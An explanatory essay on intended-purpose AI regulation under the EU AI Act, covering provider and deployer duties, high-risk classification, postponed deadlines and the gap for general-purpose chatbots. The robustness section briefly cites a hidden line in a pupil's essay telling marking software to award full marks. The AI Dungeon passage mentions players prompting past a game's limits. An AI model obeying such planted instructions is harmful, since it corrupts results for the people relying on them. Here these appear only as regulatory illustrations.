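# Regulating AI by intended purpose instead of licensing general-purpose models

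## Where a rule on AI can attach: the model, the product or the use

Intended-purpose regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) bases legal duties on what a product is for. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants has duties because that task is sensitive, whatever kind of AI the software contains. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), took this approach in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A different approach bases duties on what the AI model inside the product can do, or how much computing went into making it, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Some supporters of this second approach want governments to require developers to get a license before training or releasing the most powerful models.

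Critics of licensing argue that harm depends on how people use AI, so the law should regulate specific uses. Their opponents reply that a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has no single use to regulate. Judging between these arguments requires some knowledge of how a model becomes a product and which company is responsible for it at each stage.

### From a trained model to a hiring decision

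An AI model is the component that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents to find a workable definition. For the kind of AI now in wide use, they define a model as trained parameters and their architecture. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The architecture specifies how a computer combines those numbers with an input.

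A person cannot do much with a model in that state. Someone has to add at least an interface for inputs and outputs, and the result is an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

Three organisations might be involved in using a language model to make a hiring decision. A developer trains the model and sells access to it. A software company buys access, builds an office chatbot around the model and sells subscriptions to businesses. An employer with a subscription pastes in two hundred applications for a warehouse job and asks the chatbot for the best ten.

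The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's terms for each of them. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of the chatbot. The employer is a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. An applicant who used the same chatbot at home to polish a cover letter would be neither a provider nor a deployer.

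American usage can be confusing. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "application deployer" for the firm that turns a model into a product, which the AI Act calls a provider.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI provides both the GPT models and ChatGPT. An employer that commissioned a screening tool and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

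The provider of a system also defines its intended purpose. Under Article 3, that purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. Suppose the software company advertised its chatbot for drafting emails and summarising reports, and none of its documents mention ranking job applicants. If the employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants, that use is outside the intended purpose. The Act calls such a use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider could have foreseen the human behaviour or interaction with other systems that may lead to it.

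The distinction between model and system can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, not the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had led it to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, and OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restrictions applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model.

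The AI Act does not draw a clear line between a model and a system. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, note that the Act does not explicitly define "AI model". Under the test that Sun and colleagues propose, trained parameters belong to the model, while standing instructions and any database that the product consults belong to the system. A software company that added a standing instruction for its chatbot to score CVs would change only the system, but if it also trained the model further on past hiring decisions, it would change the model too.

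### What makes a model general-purpose

Until recently, developers mostly built each AI system for one job. To make a hiring tool, they might collect thousands of old applications, label each with its outcome, and train a model that could predict the label and do little else.

A general-purpose model starts without a specific purpose. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer withholds a piece of each example in an enormous body of text, images or sound and has the model predict what is missing. For a language model, the missing piece is usually the next token, a word or part of a word. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the training text as representing nearly the entire internet. An algorithm compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions more accurate. Engineers call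 this self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it. After billions or trillions of examples, the model has learned patterns that go well beyond vocabulary, such as how contracts are structured or how the parts of a computer program fit together.

Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost is one reason so many companies build on another company's model.

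In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model on narrower data or reward it for the outputs they want. This can specialize the model in a single field, for instance through further training on radiological images, but the models behind popular chatbots can still do many different tasks afterward. The user chooses the task by typing a request, known as a prompt. When the employer asks for a ranking of applicants, the request doesn't change the model's parameters, and the same model can then translate a safety notice or repair a spreadsheet formula.

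The legal definition depends more on what a model can do than on how it was trained. Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be capable of integration into a variety of downstream products. The definition includes self-supervised training as an example, not a condition. The concept also extends beyond language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks.

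A product built on a general-purpose model is not always general-purpose itself. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, as ChatGPT can. But a company could use the same model to build a customer-service bot that handles only billing questions. Hermanns and colleagues call such products specific-purpose AI, a term the Act does not use, and treat them as ordinary AI systems. The Act imposes no direct obligations on models made for one purpose, but it may impose obligations on the systems that contain them.

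### The points at which a rule can attach

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish what makes a rule apply, which they call its trigger, from what the rule then requires. They compare triggers based on uses, models and companies. A rule can also attach to the product on sale.

HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have regulated AI based on its use. It would have applied to AI used in decisions that materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking and insurance, or to opportunities such as employment. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of such AI, other than small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

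Intended-purpose regulation also depends on use, but it attaches to the product and applies before any customer has used it. The provider declares what the system is for, and duties follow from that declaration. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties. The European Commission's examples include systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain job, loan or medical treatment.

A model-level rule applies regardless of how the model is used. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. The bill used the number of operations, known as training compute, as a rough proxy for capability. Lawmakers could choose another property of the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions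 scores on tests of finding software vulnerabilities, which might identify models useful for cyberattacks.

The remaining option is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for the most advanced AI, offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable models. They cite finance as a precedent, since many American financial institutions face different requirements depending on features such as size. Such a rule could cover matters beyond the model itself, such as how a firm vets its staff or guards its research secrets.

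Governments can also act earlier in the AI supply chain, on chips, cloud computing and training data, or later, on the online platforms that distribute AI output. LawAI counts seven groups of actors along the chain, from chip designers to end users. The argument over intended purpose mostly concerns the middle of the chain.

### Duties, notifications, licences and bans

The least demanding of these rules impose duties based on classification. The company works out whether its product or model falls into a regulated class and, if so, must meet requirements such as testing, keeping records or publishing a safety plan. It does not need prior approval, but the authorities may check its work and penalise it afterwards.

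A notification requirement obliges a company to tell an authority something, for instance that it is about to begin a large training run, but the company can proceed without a reply. A licensing requirement makes it wait for permission, and a ban rules permission out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines notification and licensing. Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, and only those that submitted to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky ones. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls licensing "approval regulation" and uses the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as templates.

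The form of a rule does not follow from the place where it attaches, as a few examples show.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for hiring software | The product's intended purpose | Duties |
| Approval of new medicines in the United States | The individual product | Licence |
| Illinois law on AI therapy chatbots | The use | Ban |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model's training compute and cost | Duties |
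| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The model's capabilities | Notification and duties |
| Proposals for government approval of large training runs | The model's training compute | Licence |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Being a large developer of frontier models | Duties, including incident reports |

SB 1047 would have regulated AI at the model level without requiring a licence. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which the bill defined as certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Rules based on purpose can be severe. LawAI describes a Tennessee proposal that would make it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support, a training ban based entirely on what the training is for.

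In practice, different forms of regulation can have the same effect. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a disclosure requirement with extraordinary costs operates as a licensing scheme or a ban, since it limits how many companies can develop AI. A rule's legal label is therefore an imperfect guide to its burden. But a true licensing scheme has requirements that a simple duty may not. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* lists a dedicated agency, along with clear eligibility criteria or standards for evaluating models before they reach the market.

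The EU now has both kinds of rule. Hermanns and colleagues trace the change to the arrival of large language models in late 2022, which put pressure on legislators to extend a law they had aimed at AI with a limited number of purposes. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing, summarises the final Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce their large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence to train or release them. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply only from December 2027.

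## How the EU AI Act turns a stated purpose into duties

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's accompanying *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) traces the proposal to a February 2020 policy paper that aimed to promote the uptake of AI and to address the risks "associated with certain uses" of it. The proposal dealt with the second aim.

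The memorandum's starting point is that the techniques behind AI's benefits can also create new risks. A method for finding patterns in records could help a hospital predict how many beds it will need, but it could also lead an employer to reject applicants unfairly. Restricting the method would affect both uses. The European Council, where national leaders meet, had already asked for a narrower approach in October 2020, when it called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk.

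Hiring was an obvious candidate for regulation. The European Commission explains on its overview page for the Act that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example when applying for a job.

The draft Act left most AI alone. JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation*, a legal note from the time, describes duties concentrated on high-risk systems, with limited transparency duties for a few others, such as systems that talk to people or produce deepfakes. The draft also banned a handful of practices. The final Act has the same structure. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that detects distress in a worker's face could therefore be lawful if its purpose is safety but unlawful if its purpose is performance review.

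### The model of product-safety law

The Commission modelled the duties on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. That law states in general terms what a product must achieve, and standards bodies write the technical specifications. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must demonstrate that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part. The manufacturer then adds the CE marking to indicate conformity. National market surveillance authorities can check goods on sale and order companies to withdraw them.

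In product safety law, the manufacturer's stated purpose for a product determines how to test it. An engineer cannot judge whether a lift is safe without knowing how much weight it is meant to carry, and a toy with small parts may be safe for a ten-year-old but not for a baby. The AI Act applies the same logic to software. Because a hiring tool is more likely to violate applicants' right to equal treatment than to injure them, the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

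### What counts as the intended purpose

Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose that a provider sets includes "the specific context and conditions of use". It can therefore go beyond a label such as "recruitment software" to include the jobs and countries the software is for, the information it needs, and the role a recruiter should play. The quoted wording is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

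The documents that establish this purpose have different readers. Deployers use the instructions for use to learn what the system is for and how to use it properly. The technical documentation is for the authorities, and the provider of a high-risk system must write it before the first sale. Promotional and sales materials are for potential buyers, so a company has a commercial reason to describe the system's uses broadly in them. Because all of these count, a provider cannot safely state a narrow purpose in the instructions while its sales staff promise something broader. But the definition does not rank the documents, so it does not settle what happens when they conflict.

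The definition leaves out what the system can do and what customers actually do with it. Article 3(13) deals separately with reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once a system is high-risk, its provider must plan for such misuse, but for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk.

The legislators departed from this pattern when they banned AI "nudification". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, prohibits providers from selling a system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

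### From purpose to high-risk status

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells companies to check first that their product is an AI system, since ordinary software may fall outside the Act, and then to check its intended purpose. A system can be high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product or because its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

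Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the product-safety route. The system must be intended as a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) mentions toys, lifts and medical devices. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, AI that monitors gas concentrations in explosive environments is a safety component, but AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not.

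The 2026 amendment tied part of this test more closely to the provider's declaration. A component now fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever purpose the provider states. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it may still be a safety component because a failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

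The other route, under Article 6(2), has no such backstop. It relies on Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex names particular uses, such as scoring exams or deciding who can get a loan. A system is not high-risk merely because it is connected with one of these areas. For example, software that checks a payroll for arithmetic errors is used in employment, but it does not select or evaluate anyone. Recital 52, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, bases the high-risk classification on the severity and probability of harm.

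The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of Parliament and Council, but only within the annex's eight areas and only if the new uses pose at least as much risk as those already listed. To cover a sensitive use outside those areas, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. Article 7 lists the factors the Commission must consider. Several of these fit job applicants well, including whether people can realistically opt out, how much less power they have than the deployer, and how reversible the outcome is.

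Article 6(3) then releases some systems that Annex III would otherwise catch. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision, and it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single file format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
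- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A tool that checks a teacher's finished grades for inconsistencies is an example.
- It does preparatory work for one of the listed uses, such as translating documents that an official will read.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Having a human make the final decision does not by itself take a system out of Annex III because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, human oversight is one of the requirements that high-risk systems must meet.

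The provider applies these tests to its own product. If it claims an exemption, it must document its reasoning before the product goes on the market, enter the system in an EU database and give the authorities its assessment on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. These duties apply only to systems that fall under Annex III, so a provider that decides its product's purpose is not on that list does not have to record or register the decision under Article 6.

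### How the purpose shapes the requirements

High-risk status subjects a system to requirements on matters such as data and accuracy, but does not prohibit it. Under Article 8, compliance must take account of the system's intended purpose and the current state of the art. The requirements are the same for every high-risk system, but what they demand in practice depends on the purpose. A company that sells software for marking essays in secondary schools, for example, would have to meet them with that use in mind.

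Under Article 9, the company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the software as intended, such as unfairly low marks for pupils writing in a second language. It must estimate how serious these risks are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as a school using marks from a product sold for practice essays to decide who passes a course. The company must also consider the effects on people under 18, which matter far more for essay-marking software than for a mortgage tool. After launch, it must update the analysis with what it learns from actual use.

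This duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The remaining risk has to be "acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify who decides that. In practice, the provider makes the first judgement.

The data requirements in Article 10 depend on the purpose even more directly. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for what the system is meant to do. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Essays by Irish university students might be good data for one product but poor data for a tool that marks the work of fourteen-year-olds in Portugal. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It may exceptionally process sensitive information such as ethnic origin for this, but only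 if other data would not be enough and it follows strict safeguards.

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. It sets no minimum accuracy score, but requires the provider to choose suitable measures and thresholds before testing. For the essay software, one measure might be how often its marks match those of experienced examiners. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand attempts to manipulate it, such as a hidden line in a pupil's essay instructing the software to award full marks.

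The product's instructions must state its purpose, the circumstances that could create risks, the human oversight it needs and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A school could then learn, before relying on the software, that it is less reliable for pupils with dyslexia.

Human oversight also varies with the purpose, since Article 14 links it to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stop it, overrule its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A teacher checking thirty essays can read each one, but an examination board processing thousands overnight would need another method, perhaps a rule for sending doubtful cases to an examiner.

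The stated purpose gives words like "representative" and "accurate" a definite meaning because it identifies the people and the task to compare the system with. The weakness is that the provider writes the purpose and chooses the measures, so it could describe the purpose narrowly to make the tests easier. A narrow purpose reduces sales, though, because deployers must use the product according to its instructions, and fewer customers will buy a tool for marking practice essays in one subject.

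### Why the heavier duties fall on providers

The AI Act places most duties on providers, as the 2021 draft did. JD Supra's note describes the main obligations as the provider's, with further ones for importers, distributors and "users". The draft, reproduced in the Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), uses the same word for organisations such as employers, which the final Act calls deployers.

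Article 16 gives the provider of a high-risk system twelve obligations. The provider must meet all the requirements on risk, data, accuracy and oversight, and must run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for building and checking the product. Article 17 lists thirteen things these procedures must cover, from design control to the responsibilities of managers. The provider must also carry out the conformity assessment, keep its documentation for ten years and correct a product that does not comply.

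Deployers have a shorter list in Article 26. They must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- keep the automatic records under their control for at least six months
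- inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them

Employers must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. But deployers do not have to produce the technical documentation, test the product for accuracy or certify that it complies.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they might suffer, and how it will respond if that harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. A city council that used AI to select staff would have to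 do the assessment, while most private employers would not.

This division of duties follows from what each organisation can control. An employer cannot retrain a provider's model or inspect the data behind it, and the provider cannot ensure that a particular recruiter has time to read the applications. The division also lets the provider do the design and testing once for all its customers. The employer's duties look lighter in the Act, but proper oversight takes staff time for every vacancy. A company can also change roles. Under Article 25, for example, an employer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

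### An applicant-ranking tool from design to use

Suppose a Dutch software firm plans to sell a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. It plans to launch the tool in March 2028, after the high-risk duties begin to apply, and a logistics company plans to start using it that June. The firm documents the tool's purpose as scoring CVs and application forms against the employer's criteria so that a recruiter can choose whom to interview.

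The firm's tool is high-risk because Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The firm cannot claim an exemption on the grounds that the tool only does preparatory work for a recruiter's decision. The tool profiles applicants by using their personal data to evaluate their suitability for work, and systems that profile people cannot be exempt.

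The firm assesses its own compliance and does not need approval from an outside body, known as a notified body. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems in which notified bodies have a role. The main duties on each side are as follows.

| When | Software firm (provider) | Logistics company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Define the purpose; analyse risks; check data for bias; test against thresholds chosen in advance; build in record-keeping and human oversight | No duties yet for this tool |
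| Before launch in March 2028 | Write the technical documentation and instructions; complete the conformity assessment; draw up a declaration of conformity; add the CE marking; register the system | No duties yet for this tool |
| Before first use in June 2028 | Supply the instructions | Assign trained recruiters who can overrule the ranking; use the firm's information in any data protection impact assessment; inform workers' representatives and staff if the tool will rank current employees |
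| During use | Collect and review evidence of how the tool performs; keep the records it controls for at least six months | Follow the instructions; check the input data it controls; monitor the results; inform applicants; keep the records it controls for at least six months |
| If the tool causes harm | Investigate; inform the authorities; correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool | Alert the firm and the authorities; suspend use if the tool presents a risk |
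| After launch, for ten years | Keep the documentation available to the authorities | No equivalent duty |

During development, the firm would have to consider who might lose out. The tool may have learned from past hiring records to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in their CVs, such as someone who spent two years caring for a child. The firm could test whether equally qualified applicants with and without gaps receive similar scores. It would also need to anticipate a recruiter who interviews the top ten applicants and never opens the other applications. The tool could show the recruiter a sample of low-ranked applications with the reasons for their scores.

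Suppose that in August 2028 a recruiter notices that the tool consistently gives low scores to women returning from maternity leave. If using the tool as instructed may put applicants' rights at risk, the logistics company must suspend it and inform the firm and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the rankings have already led to a breach of EU equality law, the case is also a serious incident under the Act. The company must then notify the firm immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authority.

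The firm has to investigate the cause with the company's help. If the tool does not comply with the Act, the firm must correct it or take it out of use, and inform its other customers where applicable. One recruiter's observation could therefore protect applicants at every company that uses the tool. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, which is difficult for a recruiter who sees only a few dozen applications at a time.

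### Why the high-risk duties have not yet begun

No company has yet had to go through this process. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will now begin on 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

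The main reason was a lack of technical standards. The Act's requirements use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", and the standards are supposed to turn these into methods that an engineer can follow. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is also presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the authorities may disagree.

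According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The standards may be hard to write partly because there is no test for how much unfairness in a ranking is acceptable, as there is for the load at which a lift cable snaps.

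Governments and the Commission were also late. The amending regulation cites delays in setting up the national authorities and a lack of official guidance. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, and only for consultation.

Many hiring tools may remain outside the rules after December 2027, because the duties will not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. If a firm lawfully sells one copy of a tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. How long this lasts depends on which software updates count as significant. The rule also gives firms a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make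 a tool fairer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

As of December 2026, there is no evidence on whether the EU's high-risk duties prevent unfair decisions or how much compliance costs. The delay shows that the design needs a large body of standards and a network of authorities before it can operate, and that the EU could not put them in place on its original schedule. For now, the best evidence on purpose-based rules comes from similar rules already in force, such as those for medicine and some local hiring laws.

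## How general-purpose systems slip past duties tied to a purpose

A company that sells applicant-ranking software has to say what the product is for, or nobody would buy it, but a company can sell a chatbot without naming a specific use. Under the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, a system was high-risk, and subject to the duties that came with that status, if its provider's stated purpose was on a list of sensitive uses. A general-purpose system could avoid these duties if its provider declared no specific purpose, ruled out the sensitive uses, or left the customer to supply a purpose after the sale.

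### Where the duties fail to attach

A software company can truthfully describe its office chatbot as an assistant for writing, research and analysis. Annex III's list of sensitive uses doesn't include that purpose, so the chatbot is not high-risk. The company therefore has none of a high-risk provider's duties, such as analysing risks, checking data for bias and certifying that the product complies.

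The definition of intended purpose refers to a "specific context" of use, which suggests that a product for every office task is not a product for hiring, though somebody could argue otherwise. A claim to help with everything names no specific context. Treating the chatbot as high-risk would also have caused practical trouble. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the draft text, required providers to test a high-risk system against thresholds suited to its intended purpose. An engineer can choose an acceptable error rate for ranking warehouse applicants, but not for assistance in general.

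A provider can go further and forbid sensitive uses in its terms. The provider's own documents define the intended purpose, so a use they exclude is not an intended one, and the provider's duties again do not apply. The customer has no duty under the draft to respect the exclusion either, because users had to follow a system's instructions only if the system was high-risk. An employer that ignored the exclusion would therefore not violate the Act, though it might breach its contract.

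The maker of a specialised tool loses sales by stating a narrow purpose, but a chatbot company loses little by excluding recruitment, because its customers can still ask the chatbot to do it. This is why the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned in a 2023 brief against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The disclaimer would not protect a company whose sales staff demonstrated the chatbot on CVs, since sales statements also help determine a product's intended purpose.

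A provider must complete the documentation and the conformity assessment before it sells the product, but a user's prompt may put the product to a new use a year later, and nobody assesses the system for that use. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that generative systems differ from earlier AI because developers do not build them for a particular context, and because their ease of use allows people to apply them on an unprecedented scale.

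Even a product with a narrow declared purpose can have this problem. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. With the right prompts, players could get past the game and use GPT-3's full range of abilities. They add that a model's creators may not know everything it can do, because some abilities are discovered only when someone enters a particular kind of input. A provider in that position could not list every likely use in advance, even if it wanted to.

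### A recruiter and a chatbot under the 2021 draft

Suppose the 2021 draft had become law as written, and the employer from the earlier example pasted two hundred applications for a warehouse job into an office chatbot and asked for the best ten.

The chatbot would count as an AI system, the software company as its provider and the employer as its "user", the draft's word for a deployer. Annex III covered systems intended for screening or filtering job applications. Because the company's documents do not mention that use, the company would owe no high-risk duties. It would only have to make sure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. This would be true even if the company knew that recruiters used the chatbot to screen applications, because foreseeable misuse counted only once a system was already high-risk.

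The duties would not have passed to the employer either. Article 28 of the draft turned a user into a provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, changed the system's purpose or substantially modified it. The system had to be high-risk already. A college that bought exam-scoring software, which was high-risk, and used it to select staff would have become a provider, but a recruiter who used a chatbot to select staff would not. Users' ordinary duties under Article 29, such as monitoring the system and keeping its logs, also applied only to high-risk systems.

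On a literal reading, then, nobody would have owed the applicants any high-risk safeguards, although a dedicated tool doing the same job would have needed all of them. The applicants could still have relied on data protection and equality law.

The result changes with fairly small changes in the facts.

| Situation | Chatbot company | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells a general assistant and the recruiter types the request | A notice that people are dealing with AI | No high-risk duties |
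| The company's sales materials promote ranking applicants | All the duties of a high-risk provider | User duties, such as following instructions and monitoring |
| The employer has a contractor build a screening tool on the same model, under the employer's name | None for that tool | All the duties of a high-risk provider |

A separate company that trained the model would owe no high-risk duties in any of these situations. The draft did not define models or set separate duties for them. Even if a regulator had treated the model as an AI system, the model would have had no sensitive purpose.

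The last situation in the table is the hard one for a small employer. Suppose a haulage firm with forty staff commissions such a screening tool. As the provider, the firm must show that the training data are relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. But it has never seen the data, which might include much of the public internet. The firm must also document how the system works and protect it against attempts to corrupt the training data, and it can do neither without the developer's help. No article of the draft obliged the developer to help. A recital called on suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate", but recitals do not create duties on their own.

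Breaching the data requirement also carried the draft's highest fine, the same as for banned practices. A company could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Authorities had to take a company's size into account, so a haulage firm would probably have paid far less, but it would still have been responsible for the requirement it was least able to meet.

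### The Council's first answers

National governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT was released. They negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, and Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, wrote a compromise text for a meeting on 30 November 2021. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), proposed a new Article 52a, under which a general-purpose system would not count as having an intended purpose under the Act, and selling or using one would not in itself trigger any requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the functions the text covered, such as speech recognition and translation.

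The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes this as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. That was the effect for the systems' makers, but the text was stricter on their customers than the Commission's had been. Anyone who used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become its provider. By typing a prompt, the recruiter's employer would have gone from having no duties to having all of a provider's duties, while the chatbot company still had none. The text settled who was responsible, but the responsible party was the one with the least information.

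France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. The makers would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions and accuracy, assess their own compliance, and give information to companies building high-risk products. These duties would apply even to a pre-trained model that the customer intended to adapt.

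To deal with the missing purpose, the French drafters had providers read "intended purpose" in these requirements as any possible high-risk use. A chatbot company would no longer benefit from declaring a vague purpose, since recruitment was plainly one such use.

In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued that rules of this kind reached too far, because a versatile model can nearly always serve some high-risk purpose. Its developer might have to analyse the risks of marking exams, screening asylum seekers and scoring borrowers, even if no customer used the model for any of them. They feared that only the largest companies could afford this. They preferred to apply the high-risk rules to specific high-risk applications, with a few minimum standards for all large generative models and duties to cooperate along the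 supply chain.

The French text limited the burden with an exemption that reopened the gap. A provider could escape all these duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. If the provider learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse, it had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

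The opt-out's effect would have depended on how strictly regulators read those conditions. The company behind a popular chatbot almost always has reason to expect that some employers will ignore its terms, so a strict reading would have made the opt-out nearly useless, while a lenient one would have opened it to any developer. Opting out also removed the developer's duty to share information with customers, so a company that built a hiring tool on the model despite the exclusion would have been a high-risk provider with no right to the developer's help.

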